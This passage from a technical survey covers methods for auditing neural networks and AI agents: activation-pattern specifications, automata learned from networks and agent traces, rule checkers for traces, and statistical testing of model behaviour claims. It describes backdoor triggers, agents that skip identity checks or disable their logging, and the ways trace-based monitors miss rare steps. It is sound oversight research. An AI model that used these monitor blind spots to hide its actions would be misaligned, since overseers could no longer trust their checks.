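Their other test was on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance controller made up of 45 networks. They analysed one network with six layers of 50 units, using 384,221 recorded inputs. Fitting a tree took about 45 seconds per layer. The trees for the first five layers produced 44,971 patterns, each predicting one of the controller's five possible advisories.

Proof was much slower than mining. The best-supported pattern for "clear of conflict" in the fifth layer held on 109,417 inputs (28 per cent of the data). Reluplex proved a rule based on it within five minutes, but only after two rounds of tightening, so the proved rule may cover fewer inputs. Gopinath and colleagues also split this pattern into input properties and proved 3,600 of them, at about a minute each. Together these covered 5,532 inputs (1.4 per cent). Some other patterns with high support were still unproved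 after 12 hours.

The proved rules had two practical uses. The first was to break a hard proof into easier parts. To prove that every input in region A leads to advice B, a solver can prove that every input in A produces a certain pattern in the fifth layer, and then that this pattern always leads to B. This reduced the time for one proof from 31 minutes to 7. The second use was to show engineers properties of the network that they had not written down. For example, at one distance and pair of angles, the speeds of the two aircraft make no difference to the advice. Experts on the system confirmed that this property was valid and new to them.

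### What Prophecy adds

The original software required users to edit the code for each new kind of rule and to run the solver separately. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) is a tool that automates the method. It handles networks that predict numbers as well as classes, and it can check new inputs against the mined rules while a network is in use.

Its rules can also set thresholds on unit values. In the example network, such a rule can express the condition that on-off patterns could not: if the second unit is off and the first is at most 1.1, the output is at most 1.1.

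Prophecy tries to prove the best-supported rule for a class in up to three attempts, using a newer solver called Marabou. It first finds the range of values for each input variable and each unit in the layer across the supporting examples, then checks whether the network assigns a different class to any input within those ranges. If the proof fails, Prophecy restricts the layer to its values on one example. If that also fails, it restricts the input to that example too, which always succeeds because the class of that single input is already known. A rule reported as proved can therefore cover thousands of images or just one, so an auditor needs to know which attempt succeeded.

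The models in these proofs are small. One MNIST network has two convolutional layers (which scan an image for local features) followed by layers of 32 and 10 units. A rule for the digit 5 held on 4,332 training images, and Marabou proved it on the first attempt in 15 seconds. On new images, the rule made no mistakes and covered 78 per cent of the cases it was meant to describe. A rule for the digit 2 covered only 18 per cent of its cases. After 20 minutes, Marabou had ruled out six of the nine other digits for that rule but had run out of time on the remaining three.

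### Activation patterns as specifications

A decision tree gives many rules for each class, most of which cover few inputs. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022), Geng, Le and colleagues instead looked for one pattern per class, drawn from all the hidden layers. They call it a neural activation pattern and propose it as a specification of the class.

To mine a pattern for the digit 1, for example, they run the network on every training image of a 1 and count how often each unit is on. The pattern requires a unit to be on if it was on for at least a share δ of the images, and off if it was on for at most a share 1 − δ. All other units can be on or off. Lowering δ constrains more units, which makes the pattern stricter.

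Lowering δ makes a pattern more reliable but reduces its coverage. On an MNIST network with four layers of 256 units, the pattern for δ = 1 covered 99 per cent of the test images of 1s, but eight images of other digits also followed it, and the solver found counterexamples. With δ = 0.99, the pattern covered 84 per cent of the 1s and no other digits, and Marabou proved that the network classifies every possible image that follows it as a 1. With δ = 0.90, coverage fell to 11 per cent.

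Across all ten digits, the patterns for δ = 0.99 covered 78 per cent of the test images, while proofs about small regions around the training images covered none. Marabou also helped establish that no image can follow the patterns of two different digits.

Not every unit in such a pattern is necessary for the proof. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, removed units one at a time and left each one out if Marabou could still prove the rule without it. A pattern with fewer conditions covers more inputs, as their results for three digits on the same network show:

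| Digit | Units before | Test images covered | Units after | Test images covered | Solver calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 71.5% | 480 | 98.8% | 751 |
| 1 | 745 | 70.1% | 491 | 98.6% | 745 |
| 4 | 712 | 75.2% | 506 | 97.5% | 712 |

The starting coverage for the digit 1 is lower than the 84 per cent in the earlier paper, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable. A faster version that tests units in random groups needed 25 to 33 solver calls and reached 93 to 94 per cent coverage.

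A pattern can cover most test images and still miss much of the input space. Geng and colleagues also drew the region in which an ACAS Xu network advises "weak left" for one type of head-on encounter. A pattern mined from the whole region covered 26 per cent of it, and removing unnecessary units from the pattern raised this to 32 per cent. The network gives the same advice throughout the region, but the proof doesn't cover the other two thirds.

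### A fault can be a true rule

A mined rule describes what a network does, and that behaviour may be wrong even if the rule is proved. For example, mining the hospital's faulty risk score, g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + 2·ReLU(x1 − x2), could find the rule "if the second unit is on, the score is 3·x1 − x2", and a solver could prove it for the whole domain. The minus sign is the fault, but recognising it requires already knowing that a higher risk factor should never lower the score.

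Conditions mined from real networks can also describe faulty behaviour. Gopinath and colleagues took an image of a 1 that their MNIST network classified as a 2, mined the pattern around it, and obtained a box of images that the network also misclassifies as 2s. A developer who knows the right answer can use these images for further training. To someone who doesn't, the box would look like a description of how the network recognises 2s. Similarly, in a network with a backdoor, a solver could prove the rule "if the unit that detects the trigger is on, the output is the attacker's target".

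The same problem limits the use of patterns as specifications. Geng and colleagues suggest that their proved pattern is a "candidate machine-checkable definition of digit 1", but it defines what this network classifies as a 1. They show a test image labelled 7 that follows a verified pattern for 1, and argue that such labels are doubtful because the images are ambiguous to people as well. They may be right about the image, but the proof can't settle the question, because it would hold equally if the label were correct and the network wrong.

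Mined rules can still be useful despite this objection. The ACAS Xu experts could judge the mined rules because the inputs were distances, angles and speeds, and because they knew what good advice looked like. The programmers who used Daikon's output to find an array error were in a similar position. In both cases, people supplied the requirement and compared it with the precise statement that mining produced.

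### Taking the requirement from an older algorithm

Some networks replace older software that engineers already trust. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) derives requirements for the network from that software. Its method, SpecTRA, collects recorded decisions from several such reference algorithms and divides the input space into small cells. It keeps the cells that have enough records from every algorithm and at least one possible output that no algorithm chose. It then groups neighbouring cells into boxes. Each box becomes a precondition, and the outputs that the algorithms chose there become the permitted outputs.

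SpecTRA was tested on Pensieve, a network that chooses the picture quality for streaming video from six bit rates. Using two older algorithms as references, SpecTRA produced 30 specifications in under 30 seconds. One requires the network to choose one of the two lowest bit rates if the viewer has only four to five seconds of video stored and recent downloads have been slow. A verifier checked three versions of Pensieve, which violated 20, 22 and 28 of the 30 specifications. In one counterexample, the viewer had a single piece of video left and the last download had been slow, but the network requested the highest bit rate, while one of the older algorithms would have chosen the lowest.

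That counterexample looks like a real fault, but many of the others may not be. One of the two reference algorithms itself complied in only 87 per cent of the recorded cases that the specifications covered. The three versions of Pensieve complied in at least 96 per cent of such cases, which suggests that the violations the verifier found are rare in ordinary use. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the specifications as guidance, partly because developers adopt a network hoping it will outperform the older algorithms, which it could not do if it had to agree with them everywhere.

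The method did less well on Aurora, a network that controls how fast a computer sends data. SpecTRA produced only one specification, which requires the sending rate to go up or down under certain conditions. This rules out only an exactly unchanged rate, which a network with a continuous output would rarely produce. The verifier still ran out of time on all three versions of Aurora.

### Taking the requirement from data

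Labelled data can take the place of a reference algorithm. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) fits a decision tree to inputs and their correct answers, without using the network. Each leaf of the tree gives a box of inputs and a permitted range of outputs. A verifier can then search the box for inputs where the network's output falls outside that range. Checking a small network that predicts data speeds revealed a case in which speeds had been rising steadily but the network predicted a sharp fall.

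The quality of these specifications varied greatly between tasks. For detecting network intrusions from 78 measurements, they permitted the correct answer for 99.96 per cent of the test examples inside a box. For predicting data speeds from four past values, they did so for 72 per cent, so a network that predicted every example correctly would still break the specifications on the other 28 per cent. Specifications written by people for the same task were right 90 per cent of the time but covered only about two fifths of the examples. For a radio task with 4,096 inputs, AutoSpec's figure was 43 per cent.

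Jin and colleagues also give each specification a certificate, a lower bound on its accuracy that should hold with a stated confidence. With 50,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about 0.55 percentage points below the observed accuracy. But the calculation counts every example outside the box as correct, so a specification that covers one input in a thousand and is wrong about all of them would be 99.9 per cent accurate. The calculation also uses the same data that produced the specification, which tends to make the accuracy look too high. The certificates for all the radio task specifications held when checked on new data, even though most of the covered examples contradicted the specifications. An auditor should ask for the accuracy inside the box, measured on data not used in the mining.

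### Where there is no reference

For most of the behaviours people want to check in a language model, there is no older algorithm to use as a reference. An earlier model could be used instead, but the comparison would reveal only differences between the two models. Any fault they share would become part of the specification, and an improvement in the new model would count as a violation.

Labelled examples are easier to obtain, since people can mark answers as acceptable or unacceptable. They can show what a model should do on the kinds of input someone thought to collect, but these don't include a hidden trigger. Gopinath and colleagues describe a defence called AntidoteRT, which runs a network on clean inputs and on inputs containing a backdoor trigger, mines patterns from both, and uses them to detect the trigger in new inputs. This can work once the defender has examples of the trigger,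 but an auditor trying to find out whether a trigger exists has none.

Some requirements need neither a reference nor labels. The hospital's monotonicity requirement, for example, came from knowing what a risk factor is. "The answer must not depend on whether this is a test" is a similar requirement. Mining can help find the conditions under which a model violates such a requirement, but someone has to state the requirement first.

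### Why transformers are harder

On-off patterns suit ReLU networks because each unit has a clear off state and fixing all the states leaves a linear formula. Transformers, which underlie current language models, usually lack both features. Many use smooth activation functions whose output is almost never exactly zero. Their attention layers also use the input to compute how much weight each token gives to the others, then multiply those weights by other values that depend on the input. Even if an auditor fixed the sign of every hidden unit, the remaining function would not be linear, and the inputs that fit the pattern would not generally form convex regions.

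Size makes verification hard even in networks without attention. Geng and colleagues mined patterns from the 8,192 units in the fully connected layers of VGG-19, an image classifier, but judged that current tools could not verify them. Instead, they tested the patterns on images that two standard attacks had altered to cause misclassification, and the patterns rejected all of them. This is encouraging, but the attacks aimed only to change the classification. An attacker who knew the pattern could also try to make the altered image follow it. Large language models have millions of hidden units, and a pattern would have to describe them separately for each token.

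Prophecy's thresholds don't require an off state. Gopinath and colleagues tried them on CLIP, a transformer that matches images with captions, to find rules that predict when it correctly tells cars from trucks. They recorded 263,168 values per image from one point in the network, using 400 images that CLIP had classified correctly and 97 that it had misclassified. They tested the rules on held-out images but did not try to prove them.

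The main rule for correct classification used six values and made no mistakes on the training images. On the held-back images, it was right 67.0 per cent of the time. The figures from Gopinath and colleagues, who see potential in these results, imply that CLIP classified 100 of all 149 held-back images correctly, or 67.1 per cent, so knowing that an image fitted the rule gave no information about whether CLIP was right. The rule for errors did little better, since 4 of the 11 images that fitted it were errors, compared with 49 of all 149.

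With so many values to choose from and only 48 errors in the training images, a tree can easily find thresholds that separate the two groups by coincidence. More data might produce better rules, and the experiment is too small to rule this out. But without a solver to eliminate coincidental rules, the rules are statistical predictors, and an auditor can trust them only as much as their results on new data justify.

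## Learning automata from networks and from agent traces

Activation patterns describe how a neural network handles a single input, but many safety rules concern the order of events. For example, a rule might say that a system must not send data over a computer network after reading a file. A finite automaton can express such rules, and researchers have several methods for learning one from a system's behaviour.

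A finite automaton has a finite set of states and begins in one of them. It reads a sequence of symbols from a fixed alphabet, and each symbol moves it to its next state. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a sequence if it is in one of these states after reading the last symbol. The set of accepted sequences is the automaton's language. A language is regular if it is the language of some finite automaton.

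The file rule needs only two symbols, "read" and "write", and three states: no file read yet, file read, and rule broken. The first two states are accepting. "Read" leads from the first state to the second, "write" leads from the second to the third, and nothing leads out of the third.

### How L* learns from questions

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns an automaton from a teacher that answers two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether the language contains a given sequence. An equivalence query proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a sequence that the automaton classifies wrongly.

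L* stores the answers in a table with a row for each sequence and a column for each continuation. If two sequences have different answers in some column, they must lead to different states. To learn the file rule, L* first asks about the empty sequence, "read" and "write". The rule allows all three, so L* proposes an automaton with one state that accepts everything. The teacher returns the counterexample "read, write". L* then adds a column for the continuation "write", which separates the rows:

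| Sequence | As it stands | Followed by "write" |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | allowed | allowed |
| read | allowed | forbidden |
| read, write | forbidden | forbidden |

Adding one more symbol to any of these sequences gives a row that matches one of the three. L* therefore proposes a three-state automaton, which the teacher confirms. Learning the rule takes 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

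Learning an automaton is much easier when the learner can ask questions. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of labelled examples is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024, *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*). With a teacher to answer its queries, L* finds the smallest automaton in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the automaton's size.

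### A recurrent network as the teacher

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its state vector, a list of numbers, after each one. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) used such networks as teachers for L*. The networks classified sequences as accepted or rejected, so running a network once on a sequence answers a membership query.

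Equivalence queries are hard to answer, because nobody can run the network on every possible sequence. Weiss and colleagues approximated the answer by building a second, rougher automaton, whose states were regions of the network's state space. They looked for sequences that this automaton and L*'s automaton classified differently, and ran the network on them. If L*'s automaton was wrong about a sequence, that sequence was a counterexample. If the rougher automaton was wrong, they split one of its regions and searched again.

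Every counterexample found in this way is real, because a run of the network confirms it. But when the two automata agree, both may still differ from the network. In 54 experiments on randomly generated languages, the procedure recovered the exact training language 36 times. In one experiment, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

Even when L* does not produce a final automaton, the counterexamples can expose faults that ordinary tests miss. One network trained to recognise balanced parentheses classified all of its roughly 44,600 training sequences correctly. The search found an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted, while random sampling with the same time limit did not. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the search found that it also accepted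 the invalid address "25.net". L* then ran out of time on this network, and its last complete proposal, an automaton with 134 states, did little better than chance on the training data. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned.

### Random tests and property-directed verification

Angluin also proposed a "probably approximately correct" variant, which replaces the equivalence query with random tests. The teacher draws sequences from a chosen distribution and accepts the proposed automaton if it agrees with the network on all of them. If the two disagree on a share ε of sequences, the probability that m random tests all miss the disagreement is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). Each new proposal is another chance for a bad automaton to pass, so the number of tests has to grow. After n earlier equivalence queries, the next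 one uses

m = (1/ε) · (ln(1/γ) + (n + 1) · ln 2)

tests, which keeps the total probability of accepting a bad automaton below γ. With ε and γ both at 0.0005, the first query takes about 16,600 sequences, and each later query takes about 1,400 more than the one before.

This guarantee does not cover disagreements rarer than ε under the chosen distribution. If the tester draws symbols uniformly at random from an alphabet of five, a particular ten-symbol trigger appears at a given position in about one in 10 million sequences. A network that misbehaved only after this trigger would almost certainly pass the test.

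An auditor with one rule to check may not need an accurate automaton for the whole network. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, check the rule while L* is still learning:

1. L* proposes an automaton based on its membership queries.
2. A model checker, a program that examines every path through an automaton, looks for a sequence that the automaton accepts but the rule forbids.
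3. If there is one, the procedure replays it on the network. If the network also accepts it, the network breaks the rule. Otherwise the automaton was wrong, and L* uses the sequence to correct it.
4. If there is none, random tests look for a sequence that the network accepts but the automaton rejects. L* learns from any such sequence and the process repeats. If the tests find nothing, the procedure reports that the network satisfies the rule.

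A reported violation is therefore certain, while a report of "satisfied" has only the statistical guarantee. Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared this procedure with two alternatives, using 138 rules and 30 recurrent networks:

| Method | Violations found | Average time | Average counterexample length | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing only | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
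| Learn an automaton, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed verification | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Random testing found the most violations, but it was slower and its counterexamples were about ten times as long. The choice of networks may also have helped it. Networks needed only 95 per cent accuracy on their training data to be included, so they may have had many errors that were easy to find by chance.

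The learned automaton can also turn one counterexample into a family of similar ones. In one case, the network wrongly accepted the sequence a, b, c, e, e. The first four symbols formed a loop in the automaton, and the network made the same mistake each time Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop, from 1 to 100 times. They found families like this for 81 of the 109 counterexamples.

### What happened with transformers

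A transformer has no state vector that it updates symbol by symbol, because its attention layers process the whole sequence together. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (Zhang, Wei and Sun, 2024) works around this by training a recurrent network to imitate a transformer, then extracting an automaton from that network. Of the 16 regular languages tested, the transformer had learned 11, and on these the automaton agreed with the transformer on 95 to 100 per cent of sequences. On four of the other five, agreement was 69 to 76 per cent. Some of the automata had about 30 states, although fewer than ten would have been enough for the intended language. Zhang and colleagues interpret the extra states as a sign that the transformer had memorised particular sequences.

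Adriaensen and Maene used the transformer's activations just before its output layer as the state, with no imitation step. They recovered the exact target automaton in 17 of 18 runs on six simple languages. The seventh language was parity, the set of sequences with an odd number of ones. The transformers failed to learn it for sequences longer than those in training, and the extracted automata matched the transformers' predictions at the end of long sequences only about half the time.

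Adriaensen and Maene also found that transformers trained only on valid sequences did not model the state for sequences that are already invalid. A transformer that had learned the wrong language could still get a perfect score on a common accuracy measure. This matters because language models also learn mainly from text without labelled counterexamples.

All of these transformers were small, and most of the languages had only two symbols. L* needs a table row for every combination of state and symbol, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would require at least 50,000 membership queries per state. L* also requires noise-free answers, but a language model that samples its output can answer the same query differently each time.

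### Gold's theorem on learning from examples

Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as a file search or a database lookup. If each kind of call counts as one symbol, the alphabet is small enough for automata learning. But *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) points out that nobody can query an agent thousands of times while it operates live software. The learner usually has to learn from recorded traces instead.

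Gold's 1967 theorem limits such a learner just as it limits the protocol miner. In Gold's setting, the learner receives examples of a language one at a time and revises its guess after each. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the correct language. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one, as the class of regular languages does.

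Suppose an agent repeats a search when the first attempt fails. If the traces only ever show one search, a successful learner must eventually conclude "at most one". Traces with two searches may then appear until the learner concludes "at most two", and so on. If the agent can repeat the search any number of times, such traces can make the learner revise its conclusion forever. A learner that concluded "any number" early on would avoid this, but it would be wrong about an agent that stops after three searches. Examples of sequences the agent cannot produce would resolve the ambiguity, but traces contain only what the agent did, even when it failed the task.

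*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) shows how standard algorithms go wrong when they have only such examples. On traces from a coding agent, one algorithm reached its time limit with an automaton that still had 59,510 states and could follow only 65 per cent of the average new trace. Another merged everything into a single state that accepted any sequence.

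### Automata from agent traces

Cho and colleagues have an easier goal, to record which activities directly follow which. They first convert each message in a trace into an activity, such as the name of the tool the agent called. This requires rules tailored to each dataset, though *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to guide this kind of abstraction.

Next, they put the traces into a prefix tree, in which traces share a path until they first differ. They then merge all states reached by the same activity. In the trace "user, search, edit, search, execute", both searches become one state, so the automaton has a loop from search to edit and back. Finally, they drop any transition that occurred only once in the data, unless it is the only way out of its state. The result has one state per activity plus a starting state.

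The automata had between 7 and 43 states on twelve public datasets, which include coding, web browsing and customer service. Cho and colleagues measured replay fitness, the share of a trace that an automaton can follow before it reaches a transition it lacks, and found an average of at least 0.997 on new traces in every dataset. On the eight datasets of real traces with outcome labels, the automata rejected at least 99.9 per cent of traces whose steps had been shuffled, which shows that they were not simply accepting every trace.

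However, a state that depends only on the last activity cannot enforce a rule about earlier ones. Suppose some runs go "read file, summarise, stop" and others go "search web, summarise, send". The merged automaton also accepts "read file, summarise, send", which no run contained and the file rule forbids. The automaton is therefore poor evidence about whether the agent ever sends out file contents. An auditor could still look for forbidden paths in it and then try to make the agent follow them, much as property-directed verification replays its counterexamples.

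Missing steps, such as a skipped identity check, are also hard to detect. In tests by Cho and colleagues, the automata rejected 61 to 98 per cent of traces with a single step deleted, depending on the dataset, and 77 to 100 per cent of traces with other single-step changes.

### Predicting failed runs

Replay fitness could not distinguish failed runs from successful ones, so Cho and colleagues trained a classifier on more detailed features, including how often a run visited each state, how long its messages were, and how improbable its transitions were. They report the classifier's AUROC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk score to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

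The best result on new runs was 0.94, for a telecoms customer-service task. On the one dataset with safety labels, the classifier separated unsafe runs from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.89. The automaton may account for only part of this performance, because in a matched comparison on the coding agent, features based on the automaton's states gave 0.813, compared with 0.793 for features of the sequence alone.

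An early-warning monitor for the same agent scored slightly below the baseline of raising an alarm on every run. After about a third of a run, the monitor reached an F1 score of 0.904, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. The baseline would have scored 0.914 because 84 per cent of the runs failed.

### How many traces are enough

Cho and colleagues also calculate how many traces are needed to see every transition. The coding agent's automaton has 51 transitions. Suppose each appears in a random trace with probability at least 0.01. The probability that a given transition is missing from N independent traces is then at most (1 − 0.01)^N, which is less than e^(−0.01N). The probability that any of the 51 is missing is at most 51 times as large. For 95 per cent confidence, this must be no more than 0.05:

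51 · e^(−0.01N) ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ 100 · ln(51/0.05) ≈ 693

This calculation is for seeing each transition at least once, but the last step of the method drops most transitions that occurred only once. Seeing all 51 in at least two traces takes about 920 traces at the same confidence. More importantly, the probability of 0.01 is an assumption. If the rarest transition appears in one trace in 100,000, seeing each transition even once requires about 693,000 traces by the same formula.

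### Two lessons for an audit

A learned automaton may reflect an agent's tools and tasks more than its underlying model. Cho and colleagues built a single automaton from the traces of four models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. It replayed each model's traces with a fitness of 1.000, but a high score is expected when an automaton is tested on the traces it was built from. Automata built from one model's traces also replayed the other models' traces with an average fitness of 0.96 to 0.99, so most of the structure was shared. Two models could therefore have nearly the same automaton and still differ in a way that matters for safety.

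Like the protocol miner, this method discards rare steps, which may be the ones an auditor needs to find. If an agent disabled its own logging in one run out of 2,000, that transition could be missing from the automaton. This can help when the automaton is used as a monitor, because it would fail to replay the transition if it happened again. But if the agent disabled its logging twice in the original data, the automaton would keep the transition, and later runs that included it would replay without warning. An auditor should therefore read the list of dropped transitions and check the remaining ones against a written rule.

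### Checking traces against written rules

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract explicit rules from the agent's instructions (its system prompt and tool descriptions). Language-model judges then check each trace against these rules. AgentPex also predicts a plan for each task and compares the trace with that plan.

Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 τ²-bench traces from three older models. In one trace, a customer asked an airline agent to find and cancel duplicate bookings. The agent cancelled the right two, so it received full marks on the benchmark. But it had broken its instructions by writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Of 58 traces in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned full marks, 48 contained at least one procedural violation.

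Many of these violations were minor, and the most common by far was combining a message with a tool call. More seriously, only o4-mini, of the three models, changed customers' accounts without the required identity check, which it did in seven cases. An automaton learned from pooled traces could have included skipping the check as normal behaviour.

The evidence that the judges are reliable is limited. People checked 13 of the reported violations and found no false alarms, but all 13 came from one of the three customer-service domains. Sharma and colleagues also did not test whether the judges would give the same verdicts if run again.

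*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) introduces a method of the same name that does not use a judge. People write the rules in a temporal logic, and a program checks them against the recorded tool calls, always giving the same result for the same trace. In this logic, G means "at every step" and F means "now or at some later step", so G(search → F cite) requires every search to be followed by a citation at some point. The file rule becomes G(read → not F write), which rejects a write after a read, however many steps come between them.

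AgentLTL can also check a tool call before the agent makes it, so it can block a forbidden write, but it can't detect a missing citation until the run ends. In tests with seven models on artificial arithmetic tasks, blocking a call with a warning improved compliance for five, even though the agent could override the block by repeating the call.

Those tests also showed that an agent can answer correctly without making its calls in the required order. Without any blocking, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94 per cent of the tasks correctly but passed only 15 per cent of the checks on the overall order of its calls. An agent can also satisfy a rule without doing the task. One rule required every name or number in an answer to appear in some tool's output, and an agent could satisfy it by refusing to answer.

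Experts must write the rules to use AgentLTL on a real agent, and Elkoussy and Perez do not study how often experts would get those rules wrong. The logic also can't express hyperproperties, so it can't require the agent to behave the same way with and without signs of a test.

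## Finding behavioural rules of language models by hypothesis and test

Automata and temporal logic describe the order of an agent's tool calls. Many safety claims are instead about the content of a language model's answers, such as whether it flatters users or invents sources, and it is natural to state these claims in ordinary sentences. For example, a claim might be "asked to summarise a famous novel, the model writes more than 100 words more than 20 per cent of the time". Such a claim is the language-model counterpart of a likely invariant because it fits the answers seen so far but may be false of the model's answers in general.

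Daikon could discard a candidate at the first sample that contradicted it. A rule about frequency needs a statistical test instead, because one 80-word summary doesn't contradict it. Daikon also filled in templates from a fixed library, while there is no limit to the sentences someone could write about a language model. Researchers therefore use a second language model to propose the rules, in a loop with four steps:

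1. The proposer reads some of the target model's answers and writes a candidate rule.
2. The proposer or another model writes fresh prompts that fit the rule's condition, and the target answers them.
3. An oracle scores each answer. A short program can count words, but a rule about flattery needs a judge model or a person.
4. A statistical test decides whether the scores support the rule.

The second step needs new prompts because the proposer chose the rule to fit the old answers. Fifty transcripts have thousands of features, and some will be common in the sample by coincidence. Testing a rule based on one of these coincidences on the same transcripts would always seem to confirm it.

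### Patterns and striking examples

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a pattern of behaviour from a striking example of it. If a model once tells a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine, that doesn't establish a pattern, such as the model tending to give this advice whenever a user mentions side effects. Developers can often do more with a pattern, because they then know which situations to correct.

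Madras and colleagues make a pattern testable by stating its opposite as a null hypothesis. For the rule about novels, the null hypothesis is that at most 20 per cent of the summaries exceed 100 words. Rejecting it counts as a discovery, and the discovery is false if the null hypothesis is true. The false discovery rate is the expected share of discoveries that are false.

### How often the proposed rules are false

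Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this rate for five existing methods of finding rules. The simplest, self-report, asks the target model to describe its own behaviour. Two others use a fixed set of probing prompts; one sends each prompt once, and the other sends each several times. The last two, adaptive red teaming and an investigator agent, choose new prompts based on earlier answers. In all five, a language model selects which rules to report, without a statistical test.

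The researchers used two text tasks and three image tasks. In one text task, the proposer looked for dishes for which the target model writes longer recipes in French than in English. In one of the image tasks, it looked for requests that make an image generator draw too many cats of one colour.

Nobody has a complete list of the true rules for these models, so Madras and colleagues tried to replicate each reported rule with 100 new queries. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. For false rules, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them should exceed 0.5. Doubling the number of rules with p-values above 0.5 therefore estimates how many are false. By this estimate, the five methods had false discovery rates of about 0.4 to 0.95, which is as discouraging as the share of false conditions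 in Daikon's output.

The rates also depended on which model was the proposer. On the recipe task, adaptive red teaming had a false discovery rate of 0.83 with a Gemini model as proposer and 0.08 with a Claude model. The order was reversed for the investigator agent, with 0.19 for Gemini and 0.45 for Claude. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method will be as reliable with a different proposer.

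### Measuring evidence with e-values

Suppose an auditor tests the rule about novels on 30 fresh requests, and 12 of the summaries exceed 100 words. If the true rate were 20 per cent, the probability of seeing at least 12 (the p-value) would be about 0.01. This is fairly strong evidence if the auditor tested only one rule, but an auditor who tests 100 false rules can expect about one to do as well.

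The p-values from several batches of queries cannot simply be multiplied to get a combined p-value. Three batches with p-values of 0.5 are what chance would produce, but their product is 0.125, which looks like weak evidence against the null hypothesis.

An e-value avoids this problem. It is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be read as the amount returned by a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet makes no profit on average, so a large return is evidence against the hypothesis. The return from one batch can be staked on the next, so e-values from successive batches can be multiplied.

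Madras and colleagues convert each p-value into an e-value with a formula called a calibrator:

E = κ · p^(κ − 1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance

With κ = 0.5, this becomes 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 gives 0.5/0.1 = 5, and three such batches give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the stake unchanged, and anything higher loses money. Three batches with p-values of 0.5 reduce the dollar to about 35 cents.

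A procedure called eBH then selects which rules to accept. It sorts the K candidate rules by e-value and finds the largest number k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least K/(αk), where α is the target false discovery rate. It accepts the top k rules. Suppose five candidates have e-values of 125, 30, 12, 0.7 and 0.2, and the target is 0.1. The thresholds for k = 1 to 5 are 50, 25, about 16.7, 12.5 and 10. The first two e-values meet their thresholds and the other three do not, so eBH accepts the first two rules.

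eBH keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below α through its threshold for accepting rules. When it accepts k of K candidate rules, each accepted rule has an e-value E of at least K/(αk), so 1/k is at most αE/K. Each false rule accepted adds 1/k to the share of false discoveries. Since E averages at most 1 for a false rule, each false candidate adds at most α/K on average. There are at most K false candidates, so together they add at most α on average. This holds even if the rules overlap or their evidence is correlated, as often happens with rules about one model.

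Madras and colleagues first tried adding eBH to the five existing methods, using half the queries to propose rules and the other half to test them. This brought the false discovery rates close to the target of 0.1, although self-report still had a rate of 0.19 on the image tasks. It also reduced true discoveries by 36 per cent on average.

### How DISCO adapts the number of rules

Part of that loss comes from having to fix K before the search begins. If an auditor allows for 20 rules but tests only five, the threshold for the first one is still 200, so the rule with 125 fails.

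Setting K to the number of rules actually tested would reduce the evidence needed to accept a rule, but it can break the guarantee. For example, a proposer might stop suggesting rules as soon as one has strong evidence. If a false rule has strong evidence early by chance, K stays small, and that rule needs less evidence to be accepted than if testing had continued.

DISCO, the procedure that Madras and colleagues propose, restricts what the proposer can learn during the search. In each round, the proposer picks an earlier rule or writes a new one, and DISCO tests it on a batch of fresh queries and multiplies the rule's e-value by the result. The proposer never sees the target's answers, only whether each rule's e-value is below 0.99, between 0.99 and 50, or at least 50. In their experiments, Madras and colleagues dropped rules in the lowest range and stopped testing a rule once its e-value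 reached 50 or after three batches. When the queries run out, DISCO makes a small correction to α and applies eBH with K equal to the number of rules tested.

In the worked case, the value for the rule about novels rises from 1 to 5, 25 and then 125, and testing stops after the third batch. If DISCO has tested five rules by the end, the threshold is about 50 and the rule passes. The guarantee requires that no false rule reaches 50 during the search. Madras and colleagues put the probability that one does at about 3 per cent per run on average.

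The table gives averages per run for equal numbers of queries. A rule counts as confirmed if its replication had a p-value of at most 0.05.

| Method | Text: reported | Text: confirmed | Text: false discovery rate | Images: reported | Images: confirmed | Images: false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 7.5 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 8.1 | 3.6 | 0.67 |
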